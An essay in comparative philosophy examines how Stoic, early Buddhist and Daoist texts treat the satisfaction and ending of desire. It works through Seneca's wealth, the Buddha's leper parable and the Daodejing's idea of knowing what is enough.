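Cato says that bodily advantages beside virtue are like a lamp in sunlight, a drop of honey in the Aegean, or sixpence added to the riches of Croesus. These comparisons prove less than he wants, because another sixpence would still make Croesus slightly richer. Cato makes the stricter claim that health has a different kind of value from virtue, so wisdom together with health is worth no more than wisdom alone.

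Cato also argues that a happy life becomes no happier by lasting longer. If the merit of a shoe were to fit the foot, many shoes would be no better than few, and large shoes no better than small ones. Similarly, the merit of right action lies in fitting the occasion, so duration adds nothing to it. Critics objected that if lasting health is better than brief health, lasting wisdom must be better too. Cato replies that some things gain nothing from being longer, and that nobody thinks an easy childbirth would be better if it lasted longer.

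Seneca argues similarly in a letter about early death, saying that a life is long if it is full and that a man who has idled for eighty years has hardly lived. Epicurus had also denied that more time makes life better, but his claim was about pleasure, which most people would like more of. The Stoic claim is easier to accept, because keeping a promise at the right moment doesn't become better by taking longer. But the Stoics still have a reason to want more years. Cato grants that health is worth more the longer it lasts, so a Stoic offered another healthy century should choose it, even though it won't make her happier.

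Ruth's satisfaction approaches 1 as her store of grain grows, and the Epicurean's reaches 1 at two units, but a Stoic sage's happiness is already 1 with no grain. Not every Stoic went this far. Seneca complains that even Antipater, one of the school's great authorities, gave some support to the view that good fortune can add to the highest good.

The strict view also implies that people who are nearly wise are no happier than anyone else, because happiness has no degrees. Cato says that a man drowning just below the surface can breathe no better than one on the bottom. The Stoics thought sages were rarer than the phoenix, so by their own standard practically everyone who ever studied Stoicism was unhappy. With sages so rare, nobody can check by observation that they are content. The Stoics also can't use the wise as evidence that wisdom cures greed, because they would not call anyone wise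 who still thought wealth was a good.

### Epictetus's shoe

In *The Handbook*, a short summary of his teaching, Epictetus says that the body is the measure of a person's possessions, as the foot is the measure of the shoe. Anyone who goes beyond what the foot needs will want a gilded shoe, then a purple one, then one studded with jewels, because "to that which once exceeds the fit measure there is no bound".

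Cato's shoe example shows that a satisfied need can't become more satisfied. Epictetus adds that people who go on buying anyway don't know when to stop, because they can feel when a shoe is too big but not when it has enough jewels. Cato's example of such a person is Crassus, one of the richest men in Rome, who crossed the Euphrates to start a war without even a pretext. Cato says that Crassus went only because he still lacked something.

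Epictetus overstates the danger when he says that a person who goes past the measure must be carried on as if over a precipice. Plenty of people buy one pair of red shoes and stop. His point is more convincing as a claim about reasons. The thought that justified gilding the shoes justifies adding jewels equally well, so a person who stops does so because she is bored or has run out of money. Epicurus said much the same of empty desires. Schopenhauer's difficulty about possessions also applies here, since the body, though a good measure for shoes, is a poor one for books.

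### Exercises

Epictetus expected students to change through practice, not just by hearing lectures. In the *Discourses*, he notes that anyone can say at once whether it is day or night. He asks his students whether they have practised saying just as readily, when someone shows them money, that it is not a good thing. He also tells people with bad tempers to count the days they haven't been angry.

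The *Handbook* advises beginners to give up desire for the time being. If they want things outside their control, they are bound to be disappointed, and they don't yet understand the good well enough to want it instead. They should still choose and avoid things in daily life, but lightly and with reservation. So Clara would go on doing her job and applying for better ones while training herself not to set her heart on the result.

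Students also rehearsed loss. Epictetus tells them to begin with something small, such as a favourite jug, and remind themselves that it can break. They should then work up to remembering that their wives and children are mortal. In *On a Happy Life*, Seneca says that a wise man thinks about poverty most when he is surrounded by riches, just as a general prepares for war in peacetime. However, thinking about poverty could easily make someone save harder. The exercise will reduce desire only in a person who has begun to believe that poverty isn't so bad.

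Practising poverty may help with that belief. Seneca advises his friend Lucilius to spend a few days at a time eating the cheapest food and wearing rough clothes, and to ask himself whether this is what he was afraid of. The exercise lets Lucilius test his prediction that he would be wretched on coarse bread. But a man with a villa to go back to isn't poor, and he learns little about what it's like to have no savings when a child falls ill. Seneca himself remarks that thousands of slaves and poor people live this way every day.

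Other exercises aimed to make luxuries look ordinary. Marcus Aurelius reminded himself in his private notes that his fine wine was grape juice and that his purple robe was sheep's wool dyed with the blood of shellfish. As Roman emperor, he could have all the purple he wanted, so he can't have been dismissing it because it was out of reach. But the reminders suggest that it still had some appeal for him.

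Seneca's teacher Attalus described a more lasting change. In one of Seneca's letters, Attalus says that riches had long deceived him, until he saw a whole city's worth of gold, silver and tapestry on show at an entertainment. He says he went home wanting less than when he arrived, because it had all come to seem petty. One man's story is weak evidence, though Attalus was at least describing his own experience. Psychologists have since run trials of Stoic training.

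### Seneca's fortune

Seneca was tutor and then adviser to the emperor Nero, and became enormously rich. The historian Tacitus reports that in 58 CE an enemy named Suillius asked what kind of philosophy had enabled Seneca to make 300 million sesterces in four years. Seneca himself wrote that Cato, whom Cicero used as his spokesman for Stoicism, had owned four million.

*On a Happy Life*, which Seneca probably wrote at about this time, answers such attacks. Seneca lists the charges himself: the philosopher drinks wine older than he is, plants trees that give nothing but shade, has a wife who wears earrings worth as much as a house, and owns slaves he doesn't know by sight.

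Seneca's first answer is that he isn't wise and never will be. He compares himself to a man with gout who is satisfied if the attacks come less often. His second is that even a wise man would accept the money. The wise man doesn't love riches but prefers to have them, just as he can travel on foot but would rather take a carriage. The fortune must be honestly earned and harm nobody, but if it meets those conditions, Seneca says, "raise it to whatever figure you please".

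Unlike Epictetus in his example of the shoe, Seneca puts no limit on how much a wise person may own. Suppose a Stoic faces the choice that Ruth and Amos had, between nine certain units of grain and a coin toss for ninety-nine. Her happiness isn't at stake, so she decides by the grain's value as a preferred indifferent. Cato says that preferred things can differ in degree, so ninety-nine units are presumably worth more than nine. He doesn't say whether the ninety-ninth unit is worth less than the first. If it isn't, she should accept the toss, as Amos did.

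A Stoic could try to derive a limit on wealth from the reason it is preferred. According to Stephens, preferred things usually help to keep a person in her natural condition. A second barn of grain doesn't help with that if the first already feeds her household. But Seneca says wealth is also worth wanting because it provides more scope for virtue. A poor man can show only that poverty hasn't crushed him, while a rich one can be generous and organise things on a grand scale. There are always more people to be generous to, and the Stoics taught that nature makes us care about all humanity.

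So Seneca's wise man does not have a satiable preference in the full sense. He would take more wealth if it came honestly and required no sacrifice, but he no longer feels the same about not having it. This is why the philosopher Carneades said that the Stoics and the Peripatetics differed only in their words, and why Cicero makes fun of people who won't call riches good or wish for them but are prepared to accept them. Cato insists that the difference is real, because only a Stoic can say that a wise man is happy on the rack. Both could be right, since a Stoic and a Peripatetic might bid the same sum for the same house and differ only in how they reacted to losing it.

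Seneca said that if he lost his riches, he would lose nothing else. We can't tell from his life whether this was true. Tacitus writes that in AD 62 Seneca asked Nero to take his property back, and that Nero refused. By then, being rich near Nero was dangerous, so a man who loved his money might have made the same offer. Seneca's later diet of wild fruit and running water doesn't settle the question either, because it also made him harder to poison.

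### Is grief a mistake?

The Stoics applied the same method to the love of people as to the love of jugs. Martha Nussbaum, in *The Therapy of Desire* (1994), objects that the method removes attachments worth having. If a woman believes that nothing outside her own character can affect her happiness, she can't love her husband or her friends in the ordinary way, because ordinary love would make her vulnerable to losing them.

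In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), Nussbaum agrees with the Stoics that emotions are judgments about what matters, but she thinks that some of these judgments are true. Her grief at her mother's death involved the thought that someone of great importance to her own life was gone, and she doesn't believe that clearer thinking would have shown this to be wrong. If she is right, a person who reflected well would keep some of the desires that the Stoics wanted to cure.

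The Stoics replied that a wise person still has feelings. Stephens lists three "good feelings" that remain after the passions have gone. Joy replaces pleasure, caution replaces fear, and wish, which includes kindliness and good will, replaces appetite. A wise woman, for example, enjoys her friend's company and hopes to see more of him. Cato says that nature makes parents love their children, and he even classes a friend as a good, because a friend helps produce happiness. Epictetus argues that people love what they think good, so someone who knows what is good can love.

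This reply works quite well while the friend is alive. But the Stoics recognised no good feeling to replace distress. When the friend dies, the wise woman has lost a preferred indifferent, and nothing bad has happened to her. Many people would say that if she feels no grief, she didn't love him very much.

The Stoics said that wealth isn't good because nothing is good except virtue. Anyone who thinks that her daughter's life is a good has rejected that premise, so she can't use this argument to cure her love of money while keeping her love of people as it is. Cicero reports that the Stoic Diogenes of Babylon thought that if health is a good, wealth must be one as well, because health requires it. A mother who concludes, after much thought, that her daughter's health is a good therefore has a reason to want money for as long as there is another treatment to pay for.

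## How is Buddhist practice meant to end craving?

The Stoics tried to cure a mother's fear for her daughter's health by persuading her that health isn't a good. Early Buddhists accepted that health, music and a child's company are pleasant. They taught that a pleasant feeling usually sets off a craving for more, but that someone with enough training can have the feeling without the craving.

The Buddha named craving (*taṇhā* in Pali, literally "thirst") as the origin of suffering. Epicurus thought that people who examined their desires would find a natural limit to them, but the Buddha thought that people's ordinary wants are insatiable, so they can be at peace only if craving ends. He thought that a clear understanding of those wants would end them.

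### From feeling to clinging

The Buddhist teaching of dependent origination lists twelve conditions, each of which gives rise to the next. In the middle of the list, contact with something leads to a feeling, the feeling leads to craving, and craving leads to clinging. Fink (2013) writes in *Better to Be a Renunciant* that people crave the things they don't have and cling to the things they do. Suppose Leela makes a speech at a wedding and the guests applaud. Hearing the applause is contact, and it feels pleasant. She then craves more of it. By the following spring she is clinging to the idea that she is the family's speaker, and she is hurt when a cousin asks somebody else.

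In *To Māgaṇḍiya*, a discourse from the Pali canon, the Buddha follows the sequence further. Clinging leads to becoming, becoming to birth, and birth to ageing, death and grief. He was talking about rebirth, but a reader who doesn't believe in rebirth can still recognise what happened to Leela in the sequence.

Leela can't help hearing the applause, but she can keep enjoying it and break the sequence at the next step. *The Canonical Logic of Prosperity* (Koh, 2026) describes four stages in this change. First, through insight, a person sees that a craving is unstable and depends on conditions. Mindfulness then interrupts the habit and turns the person's intention towards something wholesome. With effort, the person strengthens the new intention, and eventually acts without clinging. So Leela might notice that she is enjoying the applause and already wants more. She sees that the wanting began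 with the clapping and will fade, and she turns her attention back to the bride.

Attention of this kind deals with one craving at a time. Insight is supposed to be more thorough, because it removes the ignorance that keeps producing new cravings. The Buddha says that a person must know how sensual pleasures arise and pass away, what their allure and drawbacks are, and how to escape them. In *The Lesser Mass of Stress*, he defines their allure as whatever pleasure or happiness they give, so a meditator isn't meant to pretend that cake tastes bad. (Buddhists did sometimes use disgust, though, much as Marcus Aurelius did with his purple robe. One monk's verses describe a body decked in earrings and gems as a skeleton wrapped in skin.)

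### Three kinds of craving

The Buddha distinguished craving for sensual pleasure, craving for existence and craving for non-existence. In *Three Cheers for Tanha*, Morrison (2014) argues that craving for existence, the urge to go on being or to become something, is the basic kind. He treats craving for sensual pleasure as one form of it, and suggests that people come to crave non-existence when life has repeatedly frustrated their other cravings. On this view, someone so disappointed that he wishes he had never been born is still craving.

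The Buddha treated the wish for more life as a thirst that practice can end, whether or not another century would be pleasant. He therefore didn't need Epicurus's claim that a longer life holds no more pleasure than a short one. But a woman who enjoys her life may ask why she should give up the wish. Buddhists answer that whoever clings to life will suffer when she loses it, though she may think keeping the wish is worth that suffering.

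Morrison also retells a Buddhist story about how the present world began. Shining beings drifted through the air, feeding on delight, while a skin of sweet earth spread over the waters below. One greedy being tasted it, and craving arose. Others did the same, and their light went out. Some scholars think the story is a parody of Brahmin beliefs about creation. If the story is at all serious, it conflicts with Epicurus's view that wanting stops once pain and fear have gone, because the beings felt neither and still wanted the sweet earth.

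### Why no amount is enough

Fink gives several reasons why nobody can be happy for long by satisfying desires. As soon as people satisfy one desire, another takes its place. Whatever they get will eventually break, leave or die. Even while they have it, they get used to it and enjoy it less, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. And they can control very little of what happens to them.

A person can be content with things that don't last if she can replace them. Ruth's bread is gone by evening, but she can bake more tomorrow. Impermanence is a problem mainly for people who want to keep things for ever, and the belief in a self is supposed to explain why they want that. Fink says that every "my" points to an "I". A person thinks of herself as a lasting owner and tries to hold on to her house, her looks and her reputation. According to the doctrine of no-self, there is no such owner,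 only a stream of changing events. If Leela wants applause to prove what sort of person she is, she will keep needing more, because there is no fixed person whose character it could prove.

The doctrine of no-self is much more controversial than the doctrine of impermanence. Many people who know they will age and die still believe they are the same person they were at school. Someone could also accept that she is a changing process and still want that process to go well, with plenty of money. So better information would probably support only part of the Buddhist case.

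### The king who would take one more country

The discourse *About Raṭṭhapāla* is about the only son of the leading family in a prosperous town. When his parents wouldn't let him become a monk, he lay on the bare floor and refused to eat until they gave in. He became an *arahant*, a person who has ended craving for good, and later came home to visit. His father didn't recognise him and abused him, so Raṭṭhapāla ate some day-old porridge that a slave was about to throw out. The next day his father offered him lunch beside a great heap of gold and silver and begged him to come back and enjoy the wealth. Raṭṭhapāla accepted the lunch but advised his father to cart the treasure to the Ganges and tip it in.

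King Koravya was puzzled that Raṭṭhapāla had become a monk. He knew that men did so after losing their youth, health, money or relatives, but Raṭṭhapāla had lost none of these. Raṭṭhapāla replied that he had understood four of the Buddha's teachings: the world doesn't last, it gives nobody shelter, nobody owns anything in it, and it is "insufficient, insatiable, a slave to craving".

The king readily agreed that the world doesn't last. He was eighty, and he sometimes meant to put his foot in one place and put it somewhere else. He also admitted that his treasure would go to others when he died. Raṭṭhapāla then asked what he would do if a reliable man told him of a rich country to the east that his army could conquer. The king said he would conquer and rule it. He gave the same answer about countries to the west, north and south, and about one across the ocean.

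Schopenhauer's fraction, possessions over expectations, fits King Koravya well. Suppose he always wants twice as many countries as he has. With one country he wants two, and with two he wants four, so the fraction stays at one half however many he conquers. Epicurus would tell the king to want only what nature requires. Raṭṭhapāla thinks the wanting itself is the trouble, so he doesn't suggest any right number of countries.

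Koravya is an awkward example for the Buddhist side, however, because more information hasn't yet changed what he wants. Within a few minutes he agrees that he is old and often ill, and that he can't take his wealth with him, but he still wants a country across the sea. He praises each of the four teachings but doesn't say that he will give anything up.

Raṭṭhapāla is better evidence, because he turned down a fortune that he could have had that afternoon. But the monks who memorised and passed on his story had strong reason to embellish it.

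### The leper and the fire

A wandering ascetic named Māgaṇḍiya called the Buddha a "destroyer of growth" because he taught people to restrain their senses. The Buddha answered that he had indulged his own senses as a young man. He had owned three palaces, one for each season, and had spent the four months of rain in one of them with female musicians, without coming down. He said he no longer envied people who lived like that, because he had found a greater delight.

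The Buddha then asked Māgaṇḍiya to imagine a leper who burns his itching sores over a pit of embers. The burning makes the sores worse but gives him a little enjoyment. Once a doctor has cured him, he doesn't envy other lepers their fire, and he would struggle if two strong men dragged him towards the pit. The Buddha asked whether the fire had only now become painful. Māgaṇḍiya said it had always been painful, but the disease had damaged the man's senses and made it seem pleasant. The Buddha said that people who crave sensual pleasures make the same mistake, and that the more they indulge, the more they crave.

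This is the closest thing in early Buddhism to an idealized preference. The man wanted the fire when he was ill and doesn't want it now that he is well, and nobody would tell him to trust his earlier opinion. He could still use the pit, so he hasn't resigned himself to going without, and he needs no willpower to stay away.

We trust the cured leper's new opinion because his festering sores were separate evidence of disease, not merely because the opinion came later. A woman who becomes depressed may lose interest in music and feel no envy of people at concerts, but that doesn't show that music was always painful. The Buddha therefore needs separate evidence that music lovers' senses are impaired. If he says their senses must be impaired because they enjoy something painful, he has assumed what he set out to prove.

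In *The Lesser Mass of Stress*, the Buddha offers some evidence that pleasures are painful by listing what people go through to get them. Farmers, accountants and traders put up with heat, cold and mosquitoes. If they earn nothing, they grieve, and if they get rich, they worry about thieves, floods and hateful heirs. People fight their own brothers, go to war, and steal and suffer terrible punishments. These examples show that people suffer a great deal for some pleasures, but not that the pleasures are themselves painful. Singing in the bath, for instance, does no harm to the singer or anyone else. The claim that indulgence increases craving is more promising because one can check it, but it seems truer of gambling than of singing in the bath.

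The Buddha also compares Māgaṇḍiya to a blind man who treasures a filthy rag because a swindler has told him it is clean white cloth. If a doctor restores his sight, he will no longer want the rag. But until the treatment works, a blind man can't easily tell a doctor from another swindler. The Buddha tells Māgaṇḍiya to keep company with people of integrity, practise what he learns from them, and see for himself. This is a reasonable way to test the teaching, but years among people who all despise luxury might change someone's tastes even if those people were wrong about luxury.

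Fink makes a similar argument with smokers. A cigarette relieves a craving that non-smokers never had, so a satisfied smoker is no better off than they are, even ignoring the health risks. If satisfying a desire only relieves a craving, it is better not to have the craving. However, Fink grants that food is pleasant apart from relieving hunger, and that people can enjoy meals, music and friends without having craved them. This makes the end of craving more attractive, because the enjoyment could remain. But unlike the cured leper, who has no reason to prefer two fires to one, a woman who enjoys concerts without craving them may have a reason to prefer two concerts to one.

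### A better happiness

Mahānāma told his cousin, the Buddha, that greed still sometimes took hold of him even though he had long understood that it defiles the mind. The Buddha replied that even a disciple who clearly sees the drawbacks of sensual pleasure can be tempted by it until he finds a pleasure that doesn't depend on it. He said this had been true of himself before his awakening. The pleasure he meant comes with *jhāna*, a state of deep absorption in meditation.

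The early Stoics would have said Mahānāma didn't fully believe what he claimed. The Buddha accepted that Mahānāma understood the drawbacks of sensual pleasure, but thought he needed something better to enjoy. If the Buddha was right, many people could think correctly about their desires for years and still have them.

In the same discourse, the Buddha recalls meeting some Jain ascetics who stood for long periods in severe pain to wear away the effects of past misdeeds. They told him that people must reach happiness through pain, because if pleasure led to happiness, King Bimbisāra would reach it, since he lived in greater pleasure than the Buddha. The Buddha asked whether the king could go seven days without moving or speaking and feel nothing but pleasure. They admitted the king couldn't do it for even one day. The Buddha said he himself could do it for seven.

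The comparison is a little unfair to Bimbisāra, since kings don't usually seek pleasure by sitting still. His greatest pleasures may have been more intense than any the Buddha felt that week, but the Buddha's pleasure lasted longer and didn't depend on having a kingdom. A translator's note suggests that the Buddha was referring to a state in which perception and feeling stop altogether. In another discourse he defends calling this state pleasure, saying that pleasure isn't limited to pleasant feelings. The Cyrenaics, who compared Epicurus's painless state to sleep, would have objected even more strongly to calling this state pleasure.

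Ordinary jhāna doesn't raise that problem. Suppose a woman has always wanted the greatest pleasure available, and has spent her money on banquets because she knew of nothing better. If she learns to meditate and finds it much more pleasant, she can give up the banquets without changing her basic preference, because meditation gives her more pleasure for less money. Knowing this makes her easier to satisfy, unless she also wants the bliss to last a million years, which the Buddha would count as craving for existence.

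### Walking to the monastery

In the discourse *To Uṇṇābha the Brahman*, Uṇṇābha asked the monk Ānanda what the Buddha's followers were trying to achieve. Ānanda said they were trying to abandon desire, and that one of their methods was to develop concentration based on desire. Uṇṇābha objected that such a path would never end, because nobody can get rid of desire by means of desire. Ānanda asked whether he had wanted to come to the monastery, and whether that desire had gone away when he arrived. Uṇṇābha agreed that it had. Ānanda said that the desire to become an arahant likewise goes away when a person becomes one.

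The word they use for desire is *chanda*, which Buddhist writers often contrast with *taṇhā* (craving). Koh says that craving is reactive and grasping, whereas wholesome *chanda*, which he translates as "aspiration", is deliberate and mindful. He adds that Chinese translators generally used different characters for the two. But in the Pali text of *Saṁyutta Nikāya 51.15*, which records this conversation, *chanda* refers both to the desire that monks give up and to the desire they use to give it up.

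Morrison objects to treating taṇhā as simply bad. He quotes a line from the canon in which a monk "abandons taṇhā by means of taṇhā". An ancient commentary explains that the craving to become an arahant is unwholesome, but that a monk should pursue it anyway because it doesn't lead to rebirth. A later Pali work calls some taṇhā skilful. Morrison concludes that people have one general thirst, which most of them try to quench with the wrong things, like the thirsty cow drinking hot water that the commentator Buddhaghosa described.

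Koh and Morrison use the words differently, but they agree that Buddhists need strong desires to make progress. *Desires & Determination on the Path*, a modern guide to practice, makes the same point. A person following the path has to generate the desire to drop bad qualities and develop good ones. She ends her desire for awakening by satisfying it rather than suppressing it.

Ānanda's answer meets Uṇṇābha's objection, because a desire to reach a place can end on arrival. But King Koravya's desires end in the same way. Once he has conquered the country to the east, he no longer wants to conquer it, and he moves on to the west. So Ānanda also has to show that no new desire follows an arahant's last one. He says that an arahant has destroyed whatever ties a person to further existence, but the example of the walk doesn't support this claim, because Uṇṇābha presumably went on to want other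 things after he arrived.

### Householders who save

Most of the Buddha's followers had families and jobs. Koh argues that early Buddhists had an account of prosperity that applied to these followers as well as to monks. In Koh's sequence, a person replaces craving with wholesome aspiration. Joy and careful attention keep her effort going, and she arrives at contentment, or *santuṭṭhi*. Because aspiration can turn back into craving, she needs contentment to recognize when she has enough.

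Ending craving doesn't require poverty. The Buddha advises householders to earn money honestly and build it up gradually, as bees gather honey and as a termite mound grows. He names four kinds of happiness open to them: owning things, enjoying them, being free of debt and being blameless. He also says that rulers who hoard wealth cause the poverty that leads people to steal and kill.

Suppose Leela's brother Arun keeps a shop. He gives honest weight, pays his debts, saves a little each month and sleeps well when trade is slow. He seems to have everything Koh describes, but he can't work out from it how large his savings should be. Koh cites a verse in which a contented person doesn't seek "beyond measure", but the measure isn't defined there, and a termite mound has no fixed height. Arun is in much the same position as Seneca's wise man, who may keep whatever he has honestly earned. He probably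 won't work himself sick for another shop, but he has no reason to refuse one if a customer leaves it to him in her will.

Koh assembled this sequence from many discourses, some addressed to monks and others to laypeople, so it is partly a modern construction. Koh also notes that laypeople valued generosity partly because they expected it to earn them a better rebirth. A man who gives away half his income for that reason may be hoping to enjoy a great deal in his next life rather than being content with little.

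### Where contentment stops

The Buddha asked more of monks, who were to be content with any robe, food or lodging. In *The Traditions of the Noble Ones*, he says that a monk isn't agitated if he gets no lodging, and uses any he gets without becoming attached to it. The monk also doesn't look down on others for being less content. Such a monk is easier to satisfy than Epicurus, who needed at least bread and water to be happy.

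In one part of the *Aṅguttara Nikāya*, the Buddha describes four traditions of the noble ones. The first three are contentment with robes, with food and with lodging. The fourth is delight in developing good qualities and abandoning bad ones, so a monk who is content with poor lodging should still work on faults such as a bad temper.

In *Relentlessly* (the *Appaṭivāna Sutta*), the Buddha goes further and credits his awakening to discontent. He says that he refused to be satisfied with the skilful qualities he already had, and that he would gladly have let his flesh and blood dry up before relaxing his efforts. The Pali word for this discontent, *asantuṭṭhitā*, is the negative of the word for contentment. The Buddha wanted monks to be content with their robes but discontented with their character.

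This discontent seems to have an end. According to the commentary in dhamma.gift's *The Book of the Twos*, the Buddha meant that he wasn't content with jhāna until he had reached the path of arahantship. So he didn't stop even at the bliss that freed him from wanting banquets. A monk who follows his example wants a great deal for his own mind, but pursuing it takes only time, effort and a little food. A limited amount of resources is therefore enough for him, even though he may be more driven than anyone around him. Monasteries as institutions could still grow rich, as some later did.

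According to the commentary, the Buddha was striving for omniscience before his awakening, a much larger aim than his own release. Later Buddhists based the bodhisattva vow to free all beings on a similar ambition.

### Does a liberated person want anything?

In the standard description, an arahant knows that he has done his task and that nothing further remains for the sake of this world. He still seems to have mild preferences, though they don't sound like craving. After Raṭṭhapāla becomes an arahant, he tells the Buddha that he wants to visit his parents, and later he asks his father to serve lunch and stop harassing him. The Buddha tells Māgaṇḍiya that it would be wearisome to teach a man who couldn't understand.

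Indian philosophers argued about whether a person can act without desire. Framarin and Harris (2021), in *Pleasure, Desire, and Welfare in Buddhist and Hindu Texts*, discuss John Taber's work on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher who wanted to show that this is possible. Dharmakīrti's example was the Buddha, who acted from compassion. An opponent could reply that compassion is a desire. Dharmakīrti answered that "desire" usually means a motive that rests on ignorance, such as the false belief that something will last forever or belongs to oneself, and that compassion doesn't depend on a mistake of this kind. If people use "desire" for every motive, then the Buddha had one, but there was nothing wrong with it.

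Framarin and Harris leave open whether the Buddha had motives but no desires, or had only desires that don't rest on ignorance. They also observe that desires grounded in knowledge look roughly like those a fully informed, rational person would have. On this reading, if the Buddhists are right about what is true, a liberated person's wants are idealized preferences.

Morrison thinks that the arahant's thirst has been satisfied, not merely abolished. Fink says that nobody would ever act without desires in the broad sense, but that one can act without being attached to the result. For example, a man can walk towards a village, enjoy the walk, and not mind if the bridge is out. This is less convincing for a doctor hurrying to a patient, because the doctor ought to mind about the bridge. Koh says that early Buddhist sources leave open what happens to action once attachment has gone, and doesn't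 try to settle the question. Later Buddhists took it up in their debates about the compassion of arahants and buddhas.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a desire. Under any definition, the Buddha taught out of compassion. He needed very little for himself, but that didn't reduce the number of other people who were suffering.

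## What do the Daoist classics mean by knowing what is enough?

Buddhists traced craving to ignorance, which insight removes, but the *Daodejing* traces much of it to learning. It holds that people naturally want fairly little until others teach them to want jade, titles and fame. Anyone who wants to be content therefore has to unlearn those desires.

Tradition credits the *Daodejing* to Laozi, the "Old Master", and many people call the book by his name. The translator Philip Ivanhoe, in *Laozi*, treats him as a myth and the book as a collection of sayings from several sources. It was compiled near the end of a long period of war between the Chinese states, and Ivanhoe reads it partly as a protest against rulers whose greed kept the wars going. The book has eighty-one short, cryptic chapters. More than half of the text rhymes, and it contains few arguments.

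### Already rich

The Chinese term *zhizu* joins *zhi*, "to know", to *zu*, "enough". Translators often write "contentment", which loses the knowing. (Chinese Buddhists later used the same term for their own ideal of contentment.)

According to chapter 33, people who know what is enough are rich. Schopenhauer's fraction explains how someone with few possessions could be rich in this sense, since he may have everything he expects to have. But a person can know that he has enough only if he does have enough. A starving man who has stopped hoping for dinner has lowered his expectations, but he still doesn't have enough, so he can't know that he does. A merchant with full barns may have enough without knowing it.

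Chapter 44 of the Daodejing reads more like practical advice on avoiding loss and danger than a theory of happiness. The poet asks whether you care more about your name or your body, and whether your body or your property is worth more. The poet warns that people who hoard a great deal lose a great deal, and says that those who know what is enough avoid disgrace, while those who know when to stop avoid danger and last a long time.

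Chapter 46 of the Daodejing says that no misfortune is greater than not knowing what is enough, and that the contentment that comes from knowing what is enough will last.

None of these chapters specifies how much is enough. Chapter 12 comes closest when it describes sages as "for the belly and not for the eye". The belly sets a limit because it gets full, as the foot sets the size of the shoe in Epictetus's example. The eye has no such limit, since there is always something else to look at.

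### Wanting too much, or wanting at all

The oldest known copies of the *Daodejing* are bamboo slips from a tomb of around 300 BCE at Guodian in central China. They hold only part of the book, and in two places their wording changes its advice.

Chapter 46 usually opens with horses, which farmers use to haul dung in good times and armies breed for war in bad times. The slips that Henricks (2000) translates in *Lao Tzu's Tao Te Ching* don't have these lines. When the chapter includes them, the person who doesn't know what is enough is probably a king who wants another country, but in the slips it could be anybody.

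The slips also have a line, missing from Ivanhoe's version, in which "wanting too much" is the most onerous of vices. The nineteenth-century translator James Legge, whose version is on the website Sacred Texts, worked from a text in which the greatest guilt is "to sanction ambition". That is broader than the line in the slips, because it covers any approval of ambition and not only excessive desire.

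The other change is in chapter 37, which describes how a ruler should calm people whose desires have begun to stir. In the later text, simplicity frees them from desire, and then the world settles by itself. In the slips, one must instead know when one has enough. A person who follows the slips still has desires, but they can be satisfied.

We can't be sure that the original teaching was the moderate one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laozi* notes that the slips may be selections from a longer book, and the slips too describe a sage who "desires not to desire". But both versions of chapter 19 tell people to have few desires rather than none.

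### How people learn to want

Chapter 3 of the Daodejing advises rulers not to honour the worthy, so that people won't compete, and not to prize rare goods, so that people won't steal. It also advises them not to display desirable things, so that people's hearts will stay calm.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the distinction between rare and common does no harm until people start treating rare things as better. Suppose that green pebbles are rare in a village, but the children still throw them at each other by the stream. Then a magistrate arrives with a green pebble on his hat, and at the spring feast he seats the villagers according to how many they own. Within a year, people are searching the stream at night and stealing pebbles from each other's jars.

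Names make this worse. Chapter 2 of the Daodejing says that once everyone recognizes the beautiful as beautiful, there is also ugliness. Similarly, once some villagers are called "pebble families", the rest become families without pebbles. According to chapter 32, now that the world has names, people should know when to stop.

The village example also suggests why learned desires are so hard to satisfy, although the *Daodejing* doesn't say so explicitly. The villagers can satisfy their hunger regardless of what their neighbours have eaten, but whether they satisfy their new desire to outrank each other depends on how their neighbours are doing.

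The philosopher Wang Bi (226–249 CE), who wrote a commentary on the book, thought that praise could spoil even virtue. In an essay in *A Chinese Reading of the Daodejing*, he argues that when a ruler exalts fame and good deeds, people pursue the fame and become more competitive. Even affection within families becomes less sincere, because a son who hears the ruler praise devoted sons has a reason to feign devotion. Wang Bi compares this to building city walls, which brings out the war chariots.

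In chapter 12 of the Daodejing, the five colours blind the eyes, the five flavours deaden the palate, and precious goods get in people's way. Ivanhoe takes the sets of five to be conventional standards for judging sights and tastes, so he thinks the chapter recommends moderate pleasures rather than rejecting pleasure altogether. Someone who has learned to grade wines, for example, may no longer enjoy most of them.

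### Losing something every day

According to chapter 48, students gain something every day, while followers of the Way (*dao*) lose something every day, until they reach *wuwei*, or "nonaction". The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts *wuwei*, which doesn't mean idleness, with action driven by self-serving desire. In one of the two Guodian copies of chapter 64, the sage "learns how to unlearn" and sets no value on goods that are hard to get.

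This is an unusual way to improve someone's preferences. Ahmed, who planned to leave home too early for his train, needed one more fact, and Epicurus's students needed a course in physics. But the villagers already know all there is to know about green pebbles. Even their belief that pebbles make a person important is true at the spring feast, because everyone shares it. More information therefore won't stop a villager from wanting pebbles, and she has to stop caring where she sits at the feast instead.

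The *Daodejing* partly supports the view that reflection makes people harder to satisfy. In the Guodian version of chapter 57, the more people know, the more "oddities" they produce. By this reasoning, someone who learned about every pleasure and luxury in the world would want more of them. The text differs from that view in implying that this would make her worse off and no wiser.

Wanting not to want is an obvious problem, because it is itself a want. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes a sage, who has no urge to drink too much, from someone who drinks less by deliberately following a rule. Only the sage's preference is satisfied, but a beginner presumably has to start with the rule. Uṇṇābha raised the same problem about Buddhist practice. Ānanda answered that the desire to arrive ends on arrival, which would help here too.

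### One branch and one bellyful

In the first chapter of the *Zhuangzi*, the emperor Yao offers his throne to a hermit named Xu You. Xu You replies that Yao already governs the empire well, so the only reason to replace him would be to have the name of ruler. He says he has no use for an empire, and compares himself to a tailorbird that uses one branch in a deep forest for its nest and a mole that drinks one bellyful from a river.

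The tailorbird has a whole forest to choose from, so scarcity doesn't explain why it wants only one branch. A second branch would add nothing, just as a third unit of grain added nothing for the Epicurean who needed two. Xu You, though a figure of legend, is a better example of contentment through reflection, because tailorbirds don't reflect on their nests. He considers the offer of an empire, asks what he would want it for, and can't think of anything.

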